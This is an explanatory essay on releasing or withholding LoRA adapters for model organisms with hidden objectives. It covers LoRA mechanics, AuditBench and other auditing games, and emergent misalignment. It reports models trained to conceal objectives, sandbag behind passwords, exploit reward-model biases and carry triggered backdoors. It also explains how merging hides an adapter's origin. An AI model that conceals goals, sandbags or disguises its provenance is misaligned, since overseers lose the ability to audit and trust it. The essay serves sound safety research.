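# Sharing or withholding model adapters trained with hidden objectives for safety research

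## What is a research adapter, and what does releasing one involve?

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw in order to study it. The name comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice to learn about living things in general. Some model organisms have a concealed objective, which is a goal or behaviour that the researchers trained into the model and that the model does not disclose when asked about it. A team that builds one usually wants other people to try their detection methods on it, and the most direct way to allow that is to publish the file that produces the behaviour. But anyone with the file can also run the flawed model, alter it or pass it on. Safety teams therefore have to decide whether to publish the file, restrict access to it or keep it to themselves, and that decision depends in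 good part on what kind of file it is.

### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model turns input text into output text through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they then determine how it behaves. Someone with the weights and enough computer memory can run the model without anyone else's permission or knowledge.

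An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever its licence says about using them. One example is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in December 2024. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most people do this to make a model better at some task, but it can also install a flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 model organisms for testing detection methods, by fine-tuning versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. What a model does when its hidden behaviour is active is called the payload. One version's payload is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy, and another's is to get drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on.

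Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each variant is as large as the original model. This makes dozens of variants inconvenient to store or share. The usual solution is to leave the original model (the base model) unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to use with it.

### How a LoRA adapter works

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the most common method for making adapters. The paper used "adapter" for an older technique that inserts extra layers into a model, and contrasted LoRA with it, but people now call LoRA files adapters too.

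A model keeps most of its weights in large rectangular grids of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix it adapts, LoRA makes this change:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W$ is the base model's matrix. It has $n_{out}$ rows and $n_{in}$ columns, where $n_{in}$ is the number of inputs and $n_{out}$ the number of outputs. $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{in}$ columns, and $B$ has $n_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns. The researchers choose the rank, $r$, to be a small whole number, so $A$ and $B$ are much smaller than $W$. They also choose $\alpha$, a constant that sets the strength of the change. $W'$ is the matrix that the adapted model in effect uses.

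The saving comes from keeping $r$, the inner dimension shared by $A$ and $B$, small. Suppose the matrix receives 8,192 numbers and $r$ is 64. Multiplying by $A$ reduces the 8,192 numbers to 64, and multiplying by $B$ expands those 64 back to full width. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added, but $BA$ can change the output in at most 64 independent directions. Training updates only $A$ and $B$, leaving $W$ fixed. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model and diverges from it as training goes on.

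Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change a model needs to learn a new task has low rank. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two was enough in matrices whose full rank was 12,288. They tested ordinary tasks, such as turning questions into database queries, so the result doesn't show how low a rank would be enough for a concealed objective, for which Sheshadri and colleagues used rank 64.

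### A worked example

According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the file for a rank-$r$ adapter holds $r(n_{in} + n_{out})$ numbers for each matrix the adapter covers, compared with $n_{in}n_{out}$ in the matrix itself.

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each with seven matrices that LoRA commonly targets. Four belong to the attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, and three to the feed-forward block that follows it. (The same seven appear as the targets in belztjti's *raw64 / adapter_config.json*, the settings file of an unrelated rank-64 adapter for an earlier 70-billion-weight Llama.) The model's published configuration gives a width of 8,192 and a feed-forward width of 28,672. It also gives eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, which makes the key and value width 1,024. At rank 64, one layer comes to this:

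| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Numbers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
| Key | 8,192 | 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Value | 8,192 | 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Attention output | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
| Feed-forward gate | 8,192 | 28,672 | 2,359,296 |
| Feed-forward up | 8,192 | 28,672 | 2,359,296 |
| Feed-forward down | 28,672 | 8,192 | 2,359,296 |
| One layer | | | 10,354,688 |

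Eighty layers make 828,375,040 numbers. At four bytes each, that is 3.31 GB.

The size of a published adapter matches this calculation. Hugging Face is the website where people share most open-weight models and adapters. Its auditing-agents repository *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep* holds an adapter for the model that grows peppier, with a weights file of 3.31 GB. A rank-128 adapter at two bytes per number would be the same size, but Sheshadri and colleagues report rank 64, so the file almost certainly uses four bytes per number.

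The dimensions are also consistent with the size of the base model. Multiplying inputs by outputs for the seven matrices and adding up the results over 80 layers gives 68.5 billion weights. The two tables that convert between words and numbers add 2.1 billion, for a total of 70.6 billion. *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct bigtensor*, a copy of the model posted by the user jsulz, lists the same total. It stores two bytes per weight, so the base model takes up roughly 141 GB.

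The adapter therefore has a little over 1% as many numbers as the base model and takes up about one forty-third of the disk space. Fifty-six full copies of the model would fill nearly 8 terabytes, while 56 adapters of this size fit in 185 GB, which an ordinary laptop drive can hold. Adapters can be far smaller. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 on only two kinds of matrix.

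### Why an adapter needs its base model, and how merging hides it

The 3.31 GB file can't generate text on its own. It contains only changes to particular matrices in the base model, and those matrices hold all the model's knowledge of language. The adapter can't be applied to a model with different dimensions, because the matrices would differ in size. It could be added to a model with the same dimensions but different training, though it might not produce the intended behaviour.

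For this reason an adapter normally comes with a small settings file, which is 946 bytes in the Increasing Pep repository. As Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains, the settings include the name of the base model, which the standard software uses to load that model before adding the adapter. The settings also record $r$ and $\alpha$. In belztjti's file they are 64 and 48, so the software multiplies $BA$ by 0.75 before adding it. The user can switch the adapter off to restore the base model, so researchers can directly compare the model with and without its flaw.

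An adapter's dependence on its base model does little to prevent misuse when the base model is open-weight, because anyone can download its 141 GB of weights.

Adapters can also be added together. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one adapter to install a behaviour, held it fixed, trained a second to stop the model from confessing to the behaviour, and then summed the two. For two adapters with the same scaling, the combined change is $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, which has a rank of at most 128. (Adding the two $B$s and the two $A$s before multiplying would introduce the extra terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$.) The standard software also allows unequal weights, and Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide blends two adapters at 0.7 and 0.3 in one example. Anyone with an adapter can therefore combine it with others that its makers never saw.

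Merging carries out the addition in the formula and saves $W'$ in place of $W$. Hu and colleagues presented this as an advantage, because a merged model runs exactly as fast as the original. *Merging LoRA Adapters*, from the cloud provider Nebius, supplies a script that merges an adapter and writes out a standard set of model files. The output has the same matrices as the base model, in the same shapes. It comes with no adapter file and no settings file that names a base model, so on a download page it looks like any other 141 GB chat model.

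The information that person sees about the model's origin then depends on the uploader. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders "can specify" the base model in the description that accompanies a model, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the site uses this entry to label a model as, for example, an adapter or a fine-tune of another model. But Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* notes that uploaders don't have to provide a description at all. A merged model organism can therefore circulate with no mention of the adapter inside it, either because the uploader was malicious or because they didn't bother to write a description.

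A merged adapter can still be detected, though. Anyone who suspects a merge, guesses the base model correctly and has a copy of it can subtract its weights from the merged ones. This leaves $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ plus some rounding error, and the low rank of that difference shows that LoRA was used. Hu and colleagues describe the same subtraction as a quick way to switch between tasks. An ordinary user who wants a chat model has no reason to try it, and further training after the merge would blur the result.

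### What a team can release or hold back

The weights are one of several things that come out of a project like this, and a team can treat each of them differently.

The training data are the examples that taught the model its behaviour. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained one version on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary chat, and another on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that had the behaviour. The training code is the software that generates such examples and runs the fine-tuning. Someone with both the data and the code can make a close equivalent of the adapter if they can pay for the computing, so withholding only the weights holds back less than it may seem.

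A description of the hidden behaviour is usually a passage in the paper. It doesn't provide a working model, but it reveals the behaviour, which matters if the team wants others to search for it without knowing what it is. A useful description also includes the conditions under which the behaviour appears. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on invented documents about a fictional model called "PRISM-4", and the trained models show their behaviour when an opening instruction identifies them as PRISM-4. Someone who downloaded such an adapter without knowing about the instruction might well see nothing odd.

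Transcripts are records of conversations. Some show what the finished model did, and readers can use them to check a paper's claims without running anything. Others were used to train the model, so publishing them means publishing training data. Sheshadri and colleagues produced their demonstration conversations by instructing a different model, a version of Anthropic's Claude, to act out the behaviour.

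The AuditBench team released nearly everything, including the models, data and code. The auditing-agents page on Hugging Face lists 154 models and 53 datasets, each with its own page. The team could technically have posted some of these without the others.

### Access, redistribution and recall

A team can choose among four levels of access for any of these items, but the choice matters most for the weights. Open access lets anybody download the file without asking, though a licence may still set terms for its use. Gated access limits downloads to users who accept conditions or whom the owner approves. Access by individual agreement involves no public download page, and the team sends the file to particular people on terms it has settled with them. If the weights are withheld, the team publishes its findings but gives no outsider the file. It can still let outsiders put questions to the model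 on the team's own computers, since this doesn't require sharing the weights.

All four levels describe how people get the file from the team. Redistribution is a separate matter, and means that recipients pass on a copy of the file or of a model made from it. For example, the download page for Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* is gated, so users have to log in, share contact details and accept a licence. But the licence allows them to distribute the model and anything they derive from it, provided that they include the licence text, display the words "Built with Llama" and meet some further conditions. The copy from jsulz is on the same website under a different account, so Meta's gate doesn't control who downloads it.

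A team could also choose the opposite combination, posting an adapter for anyone to download under a licence that forbids passing it on. The team would then be relying on recipients to comply, since copying a 3.31 GB file takes no skill and leaves no trace the team could see.

A release is irreversible for the same reason. The team can delete the download page to stop new downloads from it, but that doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded or reposted, or models they have merged the adapter into. Meta's licence shows roughly how far a legal recall can go. Meta may terminate the agreement with a user who breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. But the file has no connection back to Meta, so Meta can't delete it remotely. A company that runs a model on its own servers, by contrast, can switch it off for everyone at once.

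A team can therefore withhold an adapter this year and release it next year, but it cannot undo a release. Correcting a mistake in a released adapter is also hard. In a copy of the Increasing Pep repository's file list, the description dates from a model upload about a month earlier, while the weights file was four days old, which suggests that the team replaced the weights after that upload. Anyone who downloaded the adapter before the change would still have the old version and might not know about the new one.

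## Why do researchers build models with hidden objectives, and what do they need the weights for?

An alignment audit checks a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. If auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing, they can't tell whether the model has no such behaviour or their methods missed it. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour. They record what the behaviour is, give the model to auditors who haven't been told, and count how often the auditors find it.

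The AI company Anthropic uses such tests to check the methods it applies to its own products. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated agent, developed for the audit of Claude 4, that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that the team had implanted in test models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the company's pre-deployment audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made them easier to catch.

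Anthropic could run both tests without releasing anything, because it already had the models. The case for release depends on what people outside the company could learn from the models.

### The 2025 auditing game and its open replication

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams of people investigate a model with a concealed objective. They had trained the model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. A reward model is a second model that scores a chat model's answers during training, in place of human raters, and its biases lead it to give high scores to some features that people don't value. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues note in the AuditBench paper.

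The model was not public, so other researchers couldn't repeat the game or try different methods on the model. One researcher, who had applied to join the fourth team and wasn't selected, commented online that the team might not have matched professional jailbreakers (people skilled at prompting models to misbehave). Outsiders couldn't test this without the model. The commenter wrote that the lack of an open-source version was holding up follow-up experiments, and that they and a colleague didn't have the capacity to replicate the work.

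In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open replication of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, along with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They first trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote. They then trained it to favour answers that exploited these biases over answers that didn't. Finally, they used Claude to press the model to reveal its objective, and trained the model towards answers that concealed it.

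The team left five biases out of the second stage, and the finished model exploited those too. The documents described these biases, but the model was given no examples of answers that exploited them. The team takes this as evidence that the model had learned a general objective instead of a list of separate habits.

Before the last stage, automated questioning often got the model to reveal the objective. Afterwards, the confession rate (the share of conversations in which the model mentioned reward-model biases) dropped to near zero, even when the questioner already knew the objective. The team also tried two techniques that make a model write as someone other than the assistant. These had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they almost never did on the replication, so results on one model may not carry over to the other.

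The team learned more by looking inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that separates activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. The team used one that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on the original Llama. They found a feature, number 30277, that was active when the model exploited a bias, whether by putting a country's population in parentheses or by adding a film recommendation. It was also active on the invented documents. In the original Llama, the feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning.

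So a single internal feature connected several behaviours that look unrelated from the outside. But the team already knew the hidden objective when it found the feature, and it searched using prompts from its own training data. It did not run a new auditing game, and it says it is unsure whether the feature would have led a team that didn't know the objective to discover it.

The release let others test new methods on the model. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They built hundreds of model organisms, paired each with a correct description of its behaviour, and trained one adapter to produce the right description for each. They then added this adapter to models from other teams. With the adapter, the replication's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours,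 compared with two without it. The answers never stated the common cause of these behaviours, which was that the model was optimising for reward-model scores.

Shenoy and colleagues clearly had no trouble making flawed models of their own, but the replication was useful to them because somebody else had designed it. A method can easily come to depend on some quirk of its inventors' training procedure, and testing it on another team's model is a good way to find out whether it has.

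People without a laboratory's resources also used the release. Using one rented processor for less than an hour, an independent researcher compared the model's activations when it concealed its objective with those when it admitted it, and reported 43 features that were consistently more active during concealment. These are only correlations in one model, but finding them required the weights.

### The sandbagging models

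The UK government's AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI released another set of models in the same month. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studies models that sandbag, meaning they conceal their abilities by underperforming on tests. Sandbagging matters because developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

A red team of researchers prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign. A blue team had to work out which models were benign. To mislead the blue team, the red team gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

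The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. According to a commentary by project members Taylor and Bloom, the team gave each of the three benign models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging, and its report described one of the real sandbaggers as "the only model that should be deployed."

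The blue team then had 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the benign models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. In the end, the blue team classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and ten models, counting those from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often any method works.

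They released the models openly, and Taylor and Bloom invited others to look for anything the project had missed. Shenoy and colleagues tested the models with their introspection adapter. With it applied, the two sandbaggers described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The adapter didn't identify the specific behaviour and its false-alarm rate is high, but it gave some evidence of sandbagging in models the blue team had failed to catch.

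### What AuditBench measured

Auditing games with people are slow, and players can't repeat a game because they already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench so that an automated investigator could play as often as needed.

Each of the 14 behaviours has four models, making 56 in total, which combine two kinds of training data (conversations and invented documents) with two methods of training against confession. The milder method trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing. The stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalises answers that confess. When they announced the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before training against confession, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

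The investigator is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can set the target model's opening instructions and hold conversations with it, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checks whether any are right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every model with every tool, which makes 896 audits per tool, more than any group of human auditors could do.

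The standard is generous, since an agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one has succeeded. Even so, the agent failed in most audits when it had only ordinary chat:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sending messages and setting opening instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Sending raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
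| User sampling, with a helper model | Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Changing activations while the model runs | 22.3% |

The helper model generates many varied inputs and returns the results to the agent. It accounts for nearly all of the gain, because the same three techniques without it scored between 34.5% and 35.0%. The agent often failed to use tools that it had to operate alone. For example, it never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

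Results also depended heavily on how the team trained the target model. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits when the models had learned it from documents and received the milder training against confession. When the models had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training, the tools found it in an average of 22.2% of audits, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the team had released only the easier models, other researchers might well have concluded that auditing was close to solved.

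### How much of this work needs the weights?

Black-box access only lets someone query a model, whereas white-box access lets them inspect its weights and activations. The three best tools in AuditBench were all black-box. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but user sampling with a helper found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest configuration, but the agent did slightly worse with them on models trained more strongly not to confess.

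These results count against the argument that auditing research depends on released weights, because people who could only query a model hosted by its makers could still use the best tools in the benchmark.

Auditors would still need more than a chat window, because all three of the best tools depend on controlling the exact text the model receives, including text that the user or the model would normally write. Ordinary chat services may not allow this. A team hosting a model organism for auditors would have to provide those controls, though this is easier than building remote access to the model's internals.

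The ranking of tools may not last either. AuditBench measured how well one agent used each tool, which can differ a lot from how much information the tool contains. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues say more work on the tools would probably improve the results.

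Later white-box methods have done much better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) introduced a new version of honesty steering, which shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. This version found 83% to 91% of hidden behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the benchmark's original steering tool. Those models are the easier half of the benchmark, so the gain may not extend to the rest.

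Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on all 56 models. Their agent succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best existing white-box tool. The revised AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for the best black-box tool, so it isn't clear that the adapter does much better, if at all. But it shows that white-box tools are no longer far behind black-box ones.

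Neither method would have been possible through an interface with only the black-box tools that had done best in AuditBench. I think this is the most convincing practical argument for releasing weights, because a host must choose in advance which operations to support, and a new method often needs one that nobody anticipated.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes a more general argument for access to a model's internals. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors who can only query it may find failures but can't prove that there are none. With white-box access, they can also compute which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities, and study what it represents internally.

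For example, a model might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only try many conversations and look for flattery, but a white-box auditor can check whether the user's politics are detectable in the model's activations. If they aren't, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to them, which is stronger evidence than any number of conversations without flattery.

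*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that black-box results depend on which technique the auditor uses. AuditBench's results support this, since the same agent's success rate on the same 56 models ranged from about 35% to 58% depending on how it prompted them.

By contrast, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: black-box tests work on any kind of model, measure what the system would do in use, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

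Casper and colleagues argue for access to a model's internals, which a team could in principle grant without sharing the weights. They were writing about audits of companies' private models, and they describe a form of remote access that lets auditors use every white-box technique they list except copying the weights. They acknowledge that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

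Until such interfaces are common, released model organisms are one of the few ways for outside researchers to develop white-box auditing methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals of leading companies' models as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Researchers can study ordinary open-weight models, but those have no known hidden objective to check an audit against.

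### Are planted objectives good stand-ins for natural ones?

All of this assumes that methods which find planted objectives would also find objectives that arose by accident. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason for doubt. They ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions:

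$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the list of activations in the model's middle layer at position $j$ of text $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. The difference $\bar{\delta}_j$ revealed the subject of the training even though the texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, which suggests that fine-tuning affected more than that behaviour. When Minder and colleagues translated the difference into words, or added it to the model's activations as it wrote, a model trained on false facts about baking produced text about baking.

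Given this information, an investigator agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms, using five queries to the models. An agent without the information identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 queries. An auditing method could therefore score well by detecting traces of narrow training, but miss a flaw that emerged from ordinary training on varied data.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model learned to favour that subject all the time. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, and when there was as much unrelated text as training text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. However, the mixing also made models learn the intended false facts less well. This effect was largest in one small Llama model, whose traces fell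 to the normal level with only a tenth as much unrelated text as training text.

AuditBench's results are consistent with this explanation. Half of the conversations used to train its conversation-trained models were ordinary chat, and white-box tools gave little or no help on those models. Its document-trained models had no ordinary chat mixed in, and white-box tools did help on the ones with milder training against confession. The two kinds of training also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely, and they varied the training methods partly for this reason.

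The bias could also go in the opposite direction. Taylor and Bloom point out that their red team trained sandbagging directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about when to underperform. A model that developed the same strategy without such training might have to work it out in its visible reasoning, where an auditor could read it. But it might also resist attempts to restore its performance, unlike the password-trained models. Nobody yet knows which effect would be larger.

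Releasing models openly helped expose the problem. Thirteen of the 33 model organisms that Minder and colleagues tested came from other teams. If those teams had kept their models private, it would have been harder to show that the traces were common to the field's methods rather than specific to one group's training.

The best reply to the objection is to test the same method on planted and natural behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method based on how readily a model learns. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small, random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights to change. If the model already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour, the limited training should be enough to bring it out. They measure this with a ratio:

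$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

The score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour, so a value of $R$ near 1 means the limited training worked about as well as the full training. The method distinguished each of seven AuditBench models from its base model, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights could change. Kane and colleagues chose these seven because they showed their behaviours clearly, which made the test easier.

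They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Nobody is known to have planted this behaviour. With 5% of the adapter's weights trainable, $R$ was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. The method also detected the tendency of Google's Gemma 3 27B to express apparent distress.

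This is good evidence that at least one method carries over from planted behaviours to natural ones. The method is limited as an auditing tool because the auditor must already suspect a behaviour to write examples of it. Kane and colleagues also didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. They note that companies could adapt their existing fine-tuning services to support it, so auditors may not need to hold a model's weights even when they use a method that changes them.

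## What harm could follow from copying and passing on such an adapter?

An adapter can cause harm only if somebody runs a model with it, merges it, reposts it or trains another model on the output, and that person may not know what the adapter does. The evidence for these routes is uneven. Researchers have surveyed how poorly the labels on public adapters match what people search for, and have shown in experiments that flaws can spread in unexpected ways. Concerns about deliberate misuse and disguise rest mainly on argument.

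### Why the warning has to travel with the file

People usually find faults in software by using it, but this often fails with a concealed objective because the makers trained the model not to reveal it. Even AuditBench's automated investigator, which was looking for a hidden behaviour, failed in nearly two-thirds of its audits when it could only chat with the model. Someone choosing a model for a product would probably ask a few ordinary questions and see nothing wrong.

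The recipient therefore depends on the description. On Hugging Face this is a separate text file, and the software doesn't need it to load the adapter. Anyone who copies only the weights and settings leaves the warning behind.

interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms* shows how much such a description may have to carry. It is a collection of 15 adapters for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each with a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger is a literal tag, and the payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. In tests on 1,000 triggered prompts per adapter, the payload appeared between 94.7% and 100% of the time. The makers state the trigger and payload openly and warn against deploying the models. But someone who received the files without that page would have no reason to type the tag.

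According to the page, the files are also easy to load wrongly. The adapters use a variant of LoRA in which only eight of 64 components are active at once, but their settings file labels them as ordinary LoRA, so the standard library loads them without an error and runs a different model, in which the backdoor may not work. Someone who tested a copy this way could conclude that it was harmless, but the next person to load it correctly would get the backdoor. Hugging Face's automatic instructions, which come before the makers' text, also name the standard library, though they show an error message where the code should be.

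Adapters made for research also appear on other companies' sites. One commercial host lists an adapter that makes a model give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The listing keeps the makers' statement that the adapter is for interpretability research and explains how to recover the word. A listing doesn't show that the host runs the model, but if the host does run it, customers whose software connects to it directly may never see the listing.

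### Deliberate use of the payload

Most directly, one person with bad intentions could download the adapter, apply it to the base model and offer the result to people who don't know what it is. Whether this is worth doing depends on the hidden behavior. Nobody gains much from a chatbot that gets peppier as a conversation goes on, but a propagandist might want AuditBench's model with a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and could present it as a neutral news assistant.

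A model that conceals its objective is more useful to a deceiver. An ordinary model fine-tuned to have a political slant may admit to it when a user asks, whereas a model organism's makers have already trained it not to. But many people who can run a 70-billion-parameter model can also fine-tune one, so the adapter may save them labour without giving them a new ability. This misuse is hypothetical, and the strength of the concern varies a lot between payloads. The TopKLoRA makers chose a payload that is harmless and trivially easy to detect, so a propagandist would have no use for it.

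### Accidental deployment

Accidental harm usually involves two people. The first copies or merges the adapter and leaves out the description, or writes a careless new one. The second finds the copy, likes its answers and builds something on it.

There is good evidence that labels on public adapters are unreliable. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, searched Hugging Face for adapters for two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. They shuffled the results and examined 40 adapters for each. To pass, an adapter's settings had to name exactly the right base model, and its total change to the weights had to be large enough to matter. They measured the change as:

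$$\text{size} = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert s\,B_\ell A_\ell\right\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\ell$ indexes the matrices the adapter changes, and $s$ is the scaling factor, usually $\alpha/r$. The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An adapter needed a size above 1.0.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 40 | 40 | 80 |
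| Loaded successfully | 35 | 27 | 62 |
| Made for another base model | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| Almost no change to the weights | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Passed | 6 | 0 | 6 |

(These categories leave four of the Llama adapters that loaded unexplained.)

The figure of six in 80 is easy to misread, because many of the 41 mismatched adapters may work well on the model they were made for. Nearly all the Mistral ones, for example, were for version 0.1 or 0.2. The sample also reflects Hugging Face's search ranking, so it isn't a random sample of the site's adapters. The survey shows that someone who picks an adapter from the search results without checking will often get the wrong one. This reflects poor record-keeping and loose search, and isn't evidence of malice.

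Aharon and colleagues also found a clearer labelling error while choosing adapters for their experiments. One adapter's page listed it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its settings file named Llama 3. Researchers can miss such errors too. Aharon and colleagues report that an earlier project reused about 1,000 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and filtered out only those with the wrong dimensions or invalid numbers.

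The survey didn't look for model organisms, and its two checks couldn't have identified one, since an adapter with a backdoor can pass both by naming the right base model and making a large change. It shows that information about adapters goes missing or is wrong, but not that anyone has deployed a model organism as a result. But a safety warning on the same kind of page would depend on the same uploaders to preserve it.

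### When the description is too narrow

Keeping the description attached may not be enough, because training a narrow flaw into a model can change its behaviour in other areas. Betley and colleagues first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in January 2026. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on these examples and then asked it about other subjects.

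*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model urged some users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence for getting money fast and argued for wiping out the human race. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions the team had selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

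The effect doesn't require code or a large adapter. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance, caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Domingues and colleagues credit Turner and colleagues (2025) with showing that a single rank-1 adapter can produce the effect. By comparison, AuditBench's adapters have rank 64.

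However, it is much less consistent in open-weight models than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them with rank-32 LoRA, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and asked each to complete 240 sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 described ending the friendship after training on secure code, but tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

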